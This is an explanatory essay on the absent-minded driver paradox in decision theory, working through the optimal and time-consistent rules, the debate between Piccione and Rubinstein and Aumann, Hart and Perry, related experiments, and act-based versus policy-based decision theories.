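# The absent-minded driver as a test of act-based and policy-based decision theories

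## What is the absent-minded driver problem, and what is the best plan?

The absent-minded driver is a problem in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. A driver must make the same decision up to twice on one journey, and he cannot tell whether he is making it for the first or the second time. The economists Piccione and Rubinstein introduced him in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997) as one of several examples of decision makers who lose information they once had. He received most of the attention, although they pointed out in a reply to their critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), that they had not meant him to be the centre of the paper. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists still discuss the problem because the best plan the driver can make before setting out seems to stop being the best once he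 is on the road.

### The story and the decision tree

A man sits in a bar late at night, planning his trip home. He has to take the highway and get off at the second exit. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, which is worth 0 to him. The second leads home, which is worth 4. If he drives past both, he cannot turn back and has to spend the night at a motel at the end of the highway, which is worth 1. These numbers are utilities, so he would be indifferent between the motel for certain and a gamble with a 1/4 chance of home and a 3/4 chance of the disastrous area.

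The two exits look alike to the driver, and he knows he cannot remember whether he has already passed one. Piccione and Rubinstein also rule out external reminders, such as a string tied to the steering wheel or a marker dropped at the roadside. For readers who find it implausible that he could forget passing one exit, they suggest imagining the seventeenth exit instead.

Game theorists draw such a problem as a tree. One branch leads from the start to the first intersection, where the driver can exit (payoff 0) or continue. Continuing leads to the second intersection, where he can exit (payoff 4) or continue (payoff 1). They draw a line around the two intersections to mark them as a single *information set*, a group of decision points that the decision maker cannot tell apart, though he knows which group he is in.

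A plan can give only one instruction for each information set. The instruction "continue at the first exit, leave at the second" would bring the driver home, but he cannot follow it because he cannot notice any difference between the two exits. Both exits must also offer the same options. If one had a third road, he could work out where he was by counting roads.

This information set is unusual because both of its decision points lie on the same path through the tree, so the driver can pass through it twice in one trip. Piccione and Rubinstein called this inability to tell apart two decision points on one path *absent-mindedness*. Ordinary forgetting is milder. In *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023) give the example of a player who submits a move in advance and must confirm it on the day of the game. A forgetful player may not remember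 which move he submitted, but he still knows that this is his second decision, whereas an absent-minded player cannot tell whether it is his first or his second.

A driver with a good memory can still be absent-minded. He might picture every intersection perfectly but fail to work out that he is at the seventeenth. An organisation can be in the same position when many agents act in turn on one standing instruction, a reading that Piccione and Rubinstein trace to a 1957 paper by the mathematician John Isbell. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) model an AI agent that its developers test in simulation before deploying it. If the simulation is good enough and the agent keeps no record of earlier runs, the test and the real task belong to the same information set.

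### Where to toss the coin

With no chance device, the driver has two plans. If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he reaches the motel and gets 1, so always continuing is the better plan. Neither plan gets him home, because that requires continuing at the first intersection and exiting at the second.

The driver could toss a coin in the bar to pick one of the two plans for the whole trip. Game theorists call this a *mixed strategy*. It gains him nothing, because the average payoff of several plans cannot exceed the payoff of the best one. If he picks "always continue" with probability r, his expected payoff is r × 1 + (1 − r) × 0 = r, which is never more than the 1 he gets by always continuing. Tossing two coins in the bar, one for each intersection, would not help either, since on the road he would not know which result to use.

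The driver can instead use a *behavioural strategy*, following the same rule at each intersection but tossing the coin afresh each time. Now the coin can come up "continue" the first time and "exit" the second, which no fixed plan and no lottery over fixed plans can achieve. With a fair coin he leaves at the first exit half the time, gets home a quarter of the time and reaches the motel a quarter of the time, for an expected payoff of 0 + 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. He cannot learn where he is from the coin, and it leaves no record of earlier tosses. It helps because it lets him act differently at two intersections he cannot tell apart, and sometimes that difference gets him home.

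This benefit depends on absent-mindedness. Piccione and Rubinstein prove, following Isbell, that where no path crosses the same information set twice, some plan without randomising does at least as well as any behavioural strategy. If each information set comes up at most once per path, the expected payoff is a straight-line function of the probabilities chosen there, and a straight line is highest at one of its ends, where one action is certain. When a path crosses the set twice, the driver's probability is multiplied by itself, and the line becomes a curve that can peak in the middle. Tewolde and colleagues state more generally that finding the best plan under imperfect recall amounts to maximising a polynomial, and that absent-mindedness raises its degree. This is computationally hard in large problems, but the driver's problem involves only a quadratic.

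Whether the driver should have a coin is open to dispute. Piccione and Rubinstein think the example is most paradoxical without one, and they see no reason why a definition of rational behaviour must assume that randomising devices are available. In most later discussion, the driver has a coin and can bias it as he likes.

### The best plan

Let p be the probability of continuing. In the bar the driver chooses one value of p for every intersection he will meet. Three things can then happen:

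- He exits at the first intersection, with probability 1 − p, and gets 0.
- He continues once and then exits, with probability p(1 − p), and gets 4.
- He continues twice, with probability p², and gets 1.

Weighting each payoff by its probability gives the expected payoff as judged before the trip:

V(p) = 0 × (1 − p) + 4 × p(1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, which is positive below p = 2/3 and negative above it. So the best plan is to continue with probability 2/3, and it is worth V(2/3) = 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3.

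| Rule at every intersection | First exit (0) | Home (4) | Motel (1) | V(p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always exit, p = 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin, p = 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1.25 |
| Best plan, p = 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 4/9 | 1.33 |
| Always continue, p = 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Tossing a fair coin at each exit gets the driver home slightly more often than the best plan does, a quarter of the time against two ninths, but it also sends him into the disastrous area half the time. Continuing with a somewhat higher probability makes him more likely to end up at the motel and less likely to end up in the disastrous area, which outweighs the slightly lower chance of getting home. Even the best plan earns far less than the 4 he would collect on every trip if he could remember whether he had already passed an exit.

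*The Absent-Minded Driver* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) separates the planning stage, when the driver is in the bar, from the action stage, when he is at an intersection. A rule for every intersection is *planning-optimal*, or ex ante optimal, if it is the best such rule as judged before the trip. The only planning-optimal rule here is p = 2/3.

### Choosing an act and choosing a policy

An agent at a decision point can choose in two ways. Under an *act-based* theory, she evaluates her options given what she believes at that point. For the driver, those beliefs would include α, his credence (degree of belief) that this intersection is the first, and q, the probability of continuing that he expects of himself at any other visit to an intersection. Under a *policy-based* theory, the agent evaluates whole rules that map situations to actions, then follows the best one. The driver can recognise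 only one situation, "I am at an intersection", so his whole policy is a single number, p.

Act-based and policy-based choice usually agree. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) argue in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that policy selection does better when the two differ, because a policy can always include "respond to what you observe in the usual way", while an agent who starts from her observations cannot always reproduce the best policy. They judge agents from a standpoint before the observation, and a defender of act-based choice may well ask why an agent who has already made it should care about that judgment.

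Five named theories recur in this debate. The usual way to tell them apart is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

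In *causal decision theory* (CDT), only the effects of the present act matter. The agent's choice can't change whether the money is already in the box, so a CDT agent takes both boxes and usually leaves with $1,000.

*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) evaluates the present act by everything it is evidence for. Taking one box is good news about what the box contains, so an EDT agent takes one. She would also avoid an act that is a symptom of something bad but not a cause of it, and many philosophers think that avoiding such an act is a mistake.

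Eliezer Yudkowsky devised *timeless decision theory* (TDT) and sketched it in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009). A TDT agent chooses as if she were setting the output of the abstract computation she runs, everywhere it runs. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs a model of her, the model's output changes with hers, so she takes one box.

*Updateless decision theory* (UDT) began with Wei Dai's post *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai's agent treats the world as a program that calls her decision algorithm, perhaps in several places, and picks the output that gives the best result when the program runs. She does not first update her probabilities based on what she has seen. The original version, UDT 1.0, picks the best output for the input received, while UDT 1.1 picks the best complete mapping from inputs to outputs.

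Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed *functional decision theory* (FDT) in *Functional Decision Theory*. An FDT agent asks which output of her decision function would have the best results. In Newcomb's problem she takes one box, because an accurate prediction depends on that function. Unlike an EDT agent, she ignores correlations that do not depend on her decision function, so she does not avoid an act merely because it is a symptom of something bad.

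Standard CDT and EDT are act-based, and UDT 1.1 is policy-based. But whether an agent chooses an act or a policy is a separate question from what she counts as a result of her choice. In the Oxford thesis *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett combines choosing policies with a causal view of what results from a choice, and calls this policy-based causal decision theory.

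### A Newcomb-like problem with no predictor

In Newcomb's problem, the agent's choice is tied to a prediction she does not cause. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar tie in a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins, who reason identically in separate rooms and so make the same choice. Both problems need a second party who copies or models the agent, and a two-boxer can reply that the predictor has set out to reward irrational people.

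The driver's problem contains no such party. Only his poor memory links his decisions at the two intersections. He has the same information and reasons the same way at both, so he should expect to settle on the same rule at both. The link is a little looser than the one between the twins, because the same rule can lead to different acts. His two coin tosses can fall differently, and he gets home only if they do. None of this divides the theories while he is in the bar. A rule he adopts there, if he sticks to it, causes his behaviour at both intersections, so a causal reasoner can endorse p = 2/3 as readily as anyone else.

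Then he reaches an intersection. He was certain in the bar that he would reach one, so he has learned nothing new about the world, and his preferences haven't changed. Under one modest principle of rationality, someone who has chosen the best plan need not reconsider it when his information and preferences are unchanged, so the driver should continue with probability 2/3. Under another, equally familiar principle, a person should always do whatever has the highest expected payoff given his current beliefs. The driver now believes that he may already have passed the first exit, which was impossible while he sat in the bar. When Piccione and Rubinstein include that belief in the calculation, they find that a different rule is best. For a person who remembers everything, the two principles always lead to the same choice.

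## Why might the driver abandon the plan at an intersection?

### Without a coin

Suppose first that the driver has no chance device, so his best plan is to continue at every intersection and spend the night at the motel. He passes both exits on every trip under this plan, so when he finds himself at an intersection, he gives probability 1/2 to each exit. Leaving the road now gets him 0 if this is the first exit and 4 if it is the second, an average of 2. Continuing gets him to the motel, worth 1, from either intersection. So he would rather leave, although in the bar he correctly worked out that leaving was the worse plan.

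Piccione and Rubinstein point out that the driver's reasoning becomes circular if he takes this thought one step further. If leaving is sensible now, it was just as sensible at the first exit, and he would have left there. Since he is still on the road, he must be at the first exit, where leaving leads to the disastrous area, so he should continue. But if he concludes that he should continue, he would have continued at the first exit too. He may therefore be at the second exit after all, and leaving looks better again.

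### With a coin

A coin gives him somewhere to stop between "always leave" and "always continue", but it does not reconcile him to his plan. Let p now be the probability of continuing that he is considering for this intersection and for any he meets later. If this is the first exit, the whole trip is ahead of him and the rule is worth V(p) = 4p − 3p². If it is the second, he gets home with probability 1 − p and reaches the motel with probability p, which is worth 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p. Weighting the two cases by his credence α that this is the first exit gives

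α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p).

The slope of this expression in p is α(4 − 6p) − 3(1 − α), or 7α − 3 − 6αp. It is zero at

p = (7α − 3)/(6α),

and if α is below 3/7 he does best to leave for certain. When α is 1, the formula gives 2/3, which is the plan he made in the bar. For any smaller α it gives a lower number, because at the second exit he always does better by leaving. The slightest suspicion that he has already passed an exit is enough to move him off the plan.

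Piccione and Rubinstein set α equal to the share of the driver's visits that would be to the first exit if he made the trip repeatedly. Under the plan he reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips out of three, so α = 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5. (They find the example just as paradoxical under the main alternative way of setting α.) The best p is then (4.2 − 3)/3.6 = 1/3, so he wants to halve his probability of continuing from the planned 2/3.

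If the driver is at the first exit, lowering p from 2/3 to 1/3 reduces his expected payoff by 1/3, since V(p) falls from 4/3 to 1. If he is at the second, the same change raises his expected payoff by 1, since 4 − 3p rises from 2 to 3. At odds of three to two that he is at the first exit, he expects to gain 0.2 by switching, because he values the new rule at 1.8 and the old one at 1.6.

People shift in the same direction in the laboratory. In *Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies*, Levati, Uhl and Zultan had 144 participants set a probability of continuing for a series of road maps, once as a plan and then twice "on the road". There were so many maps in between that participants mostly lost track of which they had seen. On the road, their average probability of continuing was 69% of what they had planned, or 85% in a version where the computer decided at random which answer applied to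 which exit. It is less clear whether they were following Piccione and Rubinstein's reasoning, because they also left more often when they guessed that they were at the second exit, even where the guess was a pure gamble. Some of them may have acted as if they knew where they were.

### The rule he would not want to change

Piccione and Rubinstein call a strategy *time consistent* if the decision maker never reaches an information set where a different strategy for the rest of the problem would give him a higher expected payoff. He must assess this using beliefs that fit the strategy under review. For a driver who has been following the rule q, that means α = 1/(1 + q), and putting this into the formula for the best p gives

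p = (4 − 3q)/6.

| Rule he has been following, q | Credence in the first exit, α | Rule he now prefers, p | Value of q before the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| 4/9 | 9/13 | 4/9 | 1.19 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 5/12 | 1.25 |
| 2/3 | 3/5 | 1/3 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1.00 |

The two rules coincide only when q = (4 − 3q)/6, which gives q = 4/9, so the only time-consistent rule is to leave with probability 5/9. If a driver started from the plan and kept revising it this way, his probability of continuing would move from 2/3 to 1/3, then to 1/2, then to 5/12, halving its distance from 4/9 at each step.

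Before the trip, this rule is worth V(4/9) = 32/27, compared with 4/3 (36/27) for the best plan, so the driver gives up a ninth of the plan's value. He would do better by tossing a fair coin at each exit. He does get home slightly more often than under the plan, on 20 trips out of 81 instead of 18, but he ends up in the disastrous area on five trips out of nine instead of three. No rule is therefore both optimal and time consistent, since the plan is the only optimal rule and this rule is the only time-consistent one.

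This does not make 4/9 a recommendation. Piccione and Rubinstein describe time consistency as a very strong test and do not offer it as a model of how the driver decides. The test assumes that he can commit, at an intersection, to what he will do later. They add that if he knows he may revise his rule again at the next intersection, he is naive to expect the commitment to hold. Still, in their reply to critics, they note that the economists Ken Binmore and Barton Lipman both gave arguments for why a rule other than the best plan could be reasonable.

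### Why this is not ordinary time inconsistency

The driver cannot both keep to his plan and maximise his expected payoff given what he now believes. People often fail to carry out their best plans, and since Robert Strotz's work in 1956 the standard explanation in economics has been that their tastes change. For example, someone resolves to save next month's pay but would rather spend it when it arrives. In other cases, a person learns how some chance event turned out. Neither has happened to the driver, who has only reached an intersection, as he knew he would.

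The claim that nothing has changed is open to question. In *Remarks on the absentminded driver*, the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz holds that the driver does learn that his circumstances have changed, even though he expected the change all along. Rabinowicz accepts that the driver will evaluate his strategy differently on the road, but thinks he has no real reason to abandon it. *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry 1997) also shows that probabilities can properly change under absent-mindedness without any new information. So the driver cannot defend his plan just by saying that he has learned nothing.

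*Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall* (Battigalli, 1997) explains why this conflict never arises with perfect recall. Suppose a person with perfect recall could gain by departing from her plan at some point. Then she can gain by changing only what she does there and, if necessary, at later points that she reaches only because of the departure. She can limit the change to those points because she will remember departing and so will recognise them. She could therefore have included the whole improvement in her plan at the start, which means that the original plan was not the best one.

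The absent-minded driver would like to improve his plan to something like "continue with probability 2/3 until you think again, then with probability 1/3", but he cannot, because he has only one information set and can give only one instruction for it.

### Control over later visits

The case for switching assumes that when the driver considers changing p, he changes it for both this intersection and the next one. This is why his calculation includes V(p), with its p² term. Piccione and Rubinstein show in a modified version of their analysis that he would have no reason to depart from the plan if he took his behaviour at the other intersection as given and chose only the present act.

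Battigalli doubts that a forgetful person can have this kind of control. If she later sees no sign that she has departed from her plan, she will assume she has followed it and do what it prescribes. His argument is clearest in a problem where the player forgets something but always knows which decision she is making. Halpern and Pass (2022), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, discuss such a problem, taken from Piccione and Rubinstein. Chance moves left or right with equal probability, and the player sees which. She can then stop and receive 2, or go on. If she goes on, she forgets what she saw and has to guess it. After a move to the left, a correct guess yields 3 and a wrong one yields −6. After a move to the right, a correct guess yields 4 and a wrong one yields −2.

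Her best plan is to stop after "left", go on after "right", and then guess "right", which earns her 3 on average. Once she has seen "left", though, she would prefer to go on and guess "left", which would earn her 3 instead of the 2 she gets by stopping. This works only if she still guesses "left" after forgetting why. On Battigalli's view she won't, because when she has to guess, she will infer from her plan that chance moved right, guess "right" and lose 6.

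Piccione and Rubinstein reply that a person who cannot pass on information may still pass on orders. An officer may be unable to describe the enemy's position to the artillery, yet able to signal whether to fire. Similarly, someone may forget a long report but remember what she decided after reading it. This is a fair answer for the guessing game, but it is harder to apply to the driver. If he remembers changing his rule at an earlier intersection, he knows that he is now at the second. He would have to remember the new number but forget how he arrived at it.

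### A credence that stays put

The driver also holds α at 3/5 while he compares different values of p. This is reasonable because nothing he does now can affect whether he has already passed an exit. But he arrived at 3/5 by supposing that he would have continued with probability 2/3 at any earlier intersection, and he could have reasoned his way to 1/3 there just as he does now.

Switching gains him something only if he is at the second exit and got there under the old rule. If he switches at every intersection, that never happens. He continues with probability 1/3 from the start, and his expected payoff is V(1/3) = 1, no more than if he had always continued.

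Switching to 4/9 only partly fixes this. A driver who follows 4/9 has a credence of 9/13, which fits his rule, but he also uses it to judge every alternative. At an intersection he values 4/9 at about 1.64 and the original plan at about 1.54, even though the plan is worth more before the trip.

Halpern and Pass describe a situation in which the argument for switching is sound. At each intersection, the driver has a small chance of getting an opportunity to reconsider his rule. He gets at most one opportunity per trip, and he remembers the new rule if he changes it. He therefore has two information sets, one for ordinary driving and one for after he has had his opportunity, and he can plan for both in the bar. As the chance of reconsidering shrinks towards zero, his best plan approaches continuing with probability 2/3 in ordinary driving and 1/3 once he has had the opportunity. These are Piccione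 and Rubinstein's two numbers, and they are consistent because they belong to a single plan.

This works only if the driver gets a chance to reconsider occasionally, not at every intersection. If arriving at an intersection were enough to make him reconsider, he would always do so first at the first exit, where the best rule is the one he already has. Halpern and Pass think Piccione and Rubinstein were implicitly assuming that the driver reconsiders occasionally and remembers the result. If so, 1/3 is the right answer to a slightly different problem, since nothing in the original story makes reconsidering rare or lets the driver remember doing it.

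### What Piccione and Rubinstein concluded

Piccione and Rubinstein did not advise the driver to abandon his plan. They called commitment to the best plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior", then wrote that they had no firm view about how to resolve the paradox. The two remarks are compatible because a driver who can bind himself in the bar should bind himself to 2/3, but this doesn't settle what he should do if he arrives at an intersection unbound and starts to calculate.

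They saw two possible ways out, one of which is to treat the driver as several independent selves, each taking the others' behaviour as fixed. The opposite assumption is that he will adopt at later visits whatever rule he adopts now. They thought both assumptions had some intuitive appeal, but that neither was valid in every case.

The other is to give up maximising expected payoff in problems of this kind. In the statistician Leonard Savage's theory, which underlies much of modern decision theory, a person assigns probabilities to states of the world that do not depend on what she does. "Being at the second intersection" is not such a state, because the driver gets there only by continuing at the first. On this view, it is a mistake to maximise expected payoff using probabilities that depend on the behaviour he is choosing.

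After a journal symposium in which other economists proposed several solutions to the paradox, Piccione and Rubinstein wrote that they were "still confused about its resolution". They were not surprised that the paradox disappears under specific assumptions about what the driver controls and when he decides. They objected only to the claim that one set of assumptions was the correct one.

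## How did Aumann, Hart and Perry argue that there is no paradox?

Of the symposium's contributors, Aumann, Hart and Perry were the most certain that a single set of assumptions was correct. They called Piccione and Rubinstein's analysis "unsound" in an early abstract of their paper, then softened this to "questionable" in the December 1996 revision. In both versions they concluded that the driver has different things to weigh in the bar and on the road, but no reason to change his decision.

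### What he decides at an intersection

Aumann, Hart and Perry start from the claim that the driver, when at one intersection, can decide what to do there but not what to do at the other, "where he isn't". If he is at the second intersection, he has already made his choice at the first. If he is at the first, he will have forgotten that intersection by the time he reaches the second, and will have to decide again. As Piccione and Rubinstein summarize this view, only wizardry would let him settle both choices from where he is.

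The driver can still predict what he does at the other intersection if he can work out what is reasonable at this one. He has the same information at both and thinks in the same way, so "whatever reasoning obtains at one must obtain also at the other", and he knows this.

Because the driver is absent-minded, he can coordinate his choices at the two intersections only before he sets out. In the bar he chooses one probability for both intersections, so he is right to maximise V(p) = 4p − 3p². At an intersection he chooses a probability for that intersection alone and has only an expectation about his choice at the other.

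### Working out the best action

Suppose the driver expects to continue with probability q at any other intersection and is considering continuing with probability p at this one.

If this is the first intersection, he leaves with probability 1 − p and gets 0. With probability p he goes on to the second, where he will leave with probability 1 − q and get 4, or continue with probability q and get 1. That averages 4 − 3q, so his choice here is worth p(4 − 3q). If this is the second intersection, his choice is still worth 4 − 3p. Weighting the two cases by his credence α that he is at the first gives

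αp(4 − 3q) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p).

In the calculation that led the driver to abandon his plan, the first term was αp(4 − 3p), which is quadratic in p. Replacing the first p with q gives αq(4 − 3p), so with p held fixed, the driver's expected payoff is a straight line in q. He therefore does best by continuing for certain or leaving for certain, unless the line is flat, in which case every probability of continuing is equally good.

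The slope of the line is α(4 − 3q) − 3(1 − α). For a driver who follows the rule q, α is 1/(1 + q), as before, and 1 − α is q/(1 + q). The slope is therefore

(4 − 3q − 3q)/(1 + q) = (4 − 6q)/(1 + q),

which is positive when q is below 2/3, negative when q is above it, and zero only at q = 2/3.

| What he expects of himself elsewhere, q | Credence in the first exit, α | Value of leaving here | Value of continuing here | Better act here |
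|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | Continue |
| 4/9 | 9/13 | 1.23 | 2.15 | Continue |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 1.33 | 2 | Continue |
| 2/3 | 3/5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | Equal |
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | Leave |

A rule is action-optimal if a driver who expects to follow it at every other visit cannot gain by acting differently at this one. The only such rule is to continue with probability 2/3, which is also the best plan he could make in the bar. If the probability were lower, he would gain by continuing for certain, and if it were higher, he would gain by leaving. The time-consistent rule, which is to continue with probability 4/9, fails badly because a driver who expects to leave that often is probably at the first exit, and he will probably get home if he drives past it.

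### Why an indifferent driver would toss the coin

At q = 2/3 the driver has no reason to depart from his plan, but he seems to have no reason to carry it out either, because he would still expect 1.6 if he ignored the coin and just drove on or left.

This hardly matters if he made the plan in the bar. He had good reasons for choosing 2/3 there, and at the intersection he needs only to check that no other probability does better.

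A driver who arrives without a plan can also reach 2/3, because he knows he reasons the same way at both intersections. Suppose he breaks the tie by continuing for certain. He would do the same at the other intersection, so he should expect q = 1. But then there is no tie, since leaving is worth 2 and continuing only 1. If he breaks it by leaving for certain, he should expect q = 0, and continuing is worth 4. The two options remain tied only if he continues with probability 2/3.

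The same situation arises in other games with randomised equilibria. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Each player is indifferent between heads and tails in equilibrium, yet only even odds are stable. Some people find this unsatisfying, since neither player gains by randomising at exactly those odds. It should bother the driver less, because the other player is himself and he could set the odds beforehand.

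The argument fails if the driver has no coin. Expecting either act then makes the other look better, so neither rule is action-optimal. Piccione and Rubinstein reject the suggestion by Aumann, Hart and Perry that this case is not particularly interesting. Milano and Perea (2023), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, summarise an analysis by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz in which a driver without a coin may end up undecided. The more confident he is that he will continue, the better leaving looks to him, until he settles at a point where the two seem equally good. On one version of Schwarz's assumptions, he then believes with probability 2/3 that he will continue, but he still has to either continue or leave.

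Some people do behave inconsistently in this case. In *Inducing Absent-Mindedness in the Lab*, Deck and Sarangi (2006) showed students a series of road maps and gave them five seconds to choose "stay" or "exit" on each. The students had to match letters at the same time, which was meant to make them forget which maps they had seen. Later they programmed a car with one instruction for both exits. A substantial number behaved as the paradox describes.

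### Plan and action in other problems

The slope of V at q is 4 − 6q, and the slope the driver faces at an intersection is that divided by 1 + q, so both are zero at q = 2/3. This match is not a coincidence of the payoffs. Before the trip, a small change in his rule affects his expected payoff through what he does at the first intersection, which he always reaches, and at the second, which he reaches with probability q. On the road, he uses α to give the two intersections the same relative weights. At the top of the curve these effects cancel, so he cannot gain by changing what he does at one intersection.

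Aumann and colleagues say that, in general, whatever is planning-optimal is also action-optimal. This result depends on how the driver sets α, and Piccione and Rubinstein note that it fails under the main alternative to the credence of 3/5.

The companion note about a forgetful passenger shows how the considerations can differ between the two stages without conflict. A car leaves the road with probability 1/2 at each of two intersections, which the passenger cannot tell apart. At the start and again at each intersection, someone offers him a $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car reaches the end of the road. At the start, the chance of reaching the end is 1/4, so he expects to lose $5 on a ticket and should refuse. At an intersection, he assigns probability 2/3 to being at the first and 1/3 to being at the second, so the chance is 1/3 and he expects to gain $3.33.

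These choices are consistent, even though he seems to change his mind. At the start, he can calculate that buying at the intersections would earn him $5 on average, because the ticket's expected gain at the second intersection outweighs its expected loss at the first. He should therefore refuse the ticket at the start and plan to buy at the intersections, and when he reaches one he will want to follow that plan.

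The converse is false, since an action-optimal rule need not be a good plan. In *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) describe an absent-minded driver who is running from a policeman. She gets 1 if she escapes and 0 if he catches her, and a camera at the second exit means he will catch her if she leaves there. Suppose he is waiting at the first exit. Her best plan is always to continue, which is worth 1, but always leaving is also action-optimal, even though it is worth 0. If she expects to leave at the second exit, she gains nothing by driving past the first. To escape, she would have to continue at both intersections, but at each one she can change only the choice she makes there.

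### One driver or two agents

Piccione and Rubinstein had already set out the same idea in their original paper, helped by discussions with Aumann and the game theorist Roger Myerson. Economists who study changing tastes often treat a person as a series of selves, one for each information set, and look for an equilibrium among them. The driver has only one information set and so only one self, who chooses for both intersections and would want to change any rule except 4/9.

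Piccione and Rubinstein's *modified multiself approach* treats the driver as two selves, one at each intersection. Each self takes the other's rule as fixed when choosing his own, and the two must use the same rule only in equilibrium. If one of them departs from it, the driver may act on different probabilities at two intersections he cannot tell apart. Piccione and Rubinstein found, as Aumann, Hart and Perry did, that leaving and continuing are both worth 8/5 under the optimal plan, and they proved that every optimal strategy is such an equilibrium. The two sides therefore agreed about the calculation but disagreed about whether it was the only reasonable one.

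Lambert and colleagues agree with Aumann, Hart and Perry, and attribute the paradox to how one interprets the driver's control over his own behaviour. They extend the approach to games with several players and prove that every finite game of imperfect recall has an equilibrium under it. Under the usual definition, the game with the policeman has no equilibrium unless the players can randomise over whole plans in advance. But they consider the approach one extreme, and accept that in some situations a player may have more control over later acts.

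Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, reached the same answer by reformulating the problem. He argued that no information set should contain two decision points on one path. In his version, two agents with identical payoffs act for the driver, and each has an even chance of being assigned the first exit. An agent who gets a turn does not know which exit he is at, but he never acts twice, so neither agent is absent-minded.

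Suppose one agent continues with probability p and the other with probability q. Half the time the first exit falls to the agent using p, and the trip is worth p(4 − 3q). Otherwise it falls to his partner, and the trip is worth q(4 − 3p). The average is

½p(4 − 3q) + ½q(4 − 3p),

and its slope in p is ½(4 − 6q), which is again zero at q = 2/3.

In *More Absentmindedness*, Lipman (1997) observed that Gilboa's argument is essentially the same as that of Aumann, Hart and Perry. Multiplying the driver's expected payoff at an intersection by (1 + q)/2, the probability that an agent gets a turn, gives Gilboa's expression. Since this multiplier doesn't depend on p, the same act is always best in both calculations.

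Lipman also thought that Gilboa's version cleared up a puzzle raised by Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern. In the bar, the driver would regard 4/3 as a fair price for giving up the trip. At an intersection, he expects 1.6 from the same plan and would turn the offer down, although he always knew he would get there. In Gilboa's game, an agent gets a turn with probability 5/6 and then expects 1.6. If he gets no turn, his partner has already left at the first exit and the payoff is 0. His expected payoff before the game is therefore 5/6 × 1.6 = 4/3, and getting a turn is good news. The single driver always gets a turn. His 1.6 is an average over visits to intersections, so it counts trips that reach the second intersection twice. These are the better trips, since none of them ends in the disastrous area.

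The two versions differ only in that Gilboa's agents have another equilibrium, in which one always leaves and the other always continues. If the one who continues is at the first exit, the driver gets home. Otherwise he ends up in the disastrous area, so the arrangement is worth 2 on average. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that one driver cannot achieve this, because he would have to leave in one role and continue in the other but cannot tell which role he is in. They also find it hard to believe that anyone would picture himself as two selves, equally likely to go first, who each take the other as given.

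Huck and Müller (2000), in *Absent-minded drivers in the lab*, tested Gilboa's game on pairs of people because they thought standard experimental methods could not make people absent-minded. When they kept matching participants with new partners, behaviour came close to the equilibrium that corresponds to the best plan. Deck and Sarangi report that when the same two people played together repeatedly, one learned to leave and the other to stay. They also caution that consideration for a partner may keep a participant from leaving, which would not affect a lone driver. The driver is more like the participants who kept changing partners, since he cannot learn to divide the roles with a self he never remembers.

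### Is a change of mind evidence about the other intersection?

Aumann, Hart and Perry had dismissed the idea that a driver's decision now could change his later behaviour, calling it a "mysterious psychic process". Piccione and Rubinstein asked in reply what mysterious psychic process would lead him to think that a change of mind now is a single event and no evidence about what he will do later, in identical circumstances. Milano and Perea similarly object that the two selves are stages of one person with the same powers of reasoning, so if one changes his choice, the other probably would too.

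Aumann, Hart and Perry can accept much of this. They agree that the driver reasons the same way at both intersections, so he must end up with p equal to q. But on their account, he checks a rule by asking what he would gain by departing from it at his current intersection, and doing so has no effect on what he does at the other one. Battigalli adopts their definition and finds it consistent with how game theorists normally treat deviations.

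They could add that if the driver's decision to switch to 1/3 is evidence that he will use 1/3 at the next intersection, it is equally good evidence that he used 1/3 at the previous one. He cannot take it as evidence about the next intersection and still keep his credence of 3/5, which was based on the old rule.

This is a good answer to the argument for switching to 1/3, but it doesn't settle how the driver should treat such evidence. He faces the same question as the agent in Newcomb's problem, whose choice is evidence about a prediction she can't affect. A causal decision theorist will think Aumann, Hart and Perry's answer is sufficient. An evidential decision theorist will want the driver to count what his choice indicates about the other intersection and adjust his credence to match.

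Aumann, Hart and Perry also complained that no one had described an explicit scenario in which the paradox arises. Piccione and Rubinstein replied that nobody could produce the barber from the barber paradox either. He is supposed to shave exactly the people who don't shave themselves, so it is contradictory to say either that he shaves himself or that he doesn't. But they offered a variant in which the driver runs a program at each intersection to compute the rational rule. He can type Y to carry out its answer, or N to replace it with a program that continues with some other fixed probability from then on. Intuitively, they say, a rational driver should always type Y. But suppose the answer is to continue with probability 2/3, the replacement continues with probability 1/3, and he believes he typed Y at any earlier intersection. Then his expected payoff is 1.6 if he types Y and 1.8 if he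 types N.

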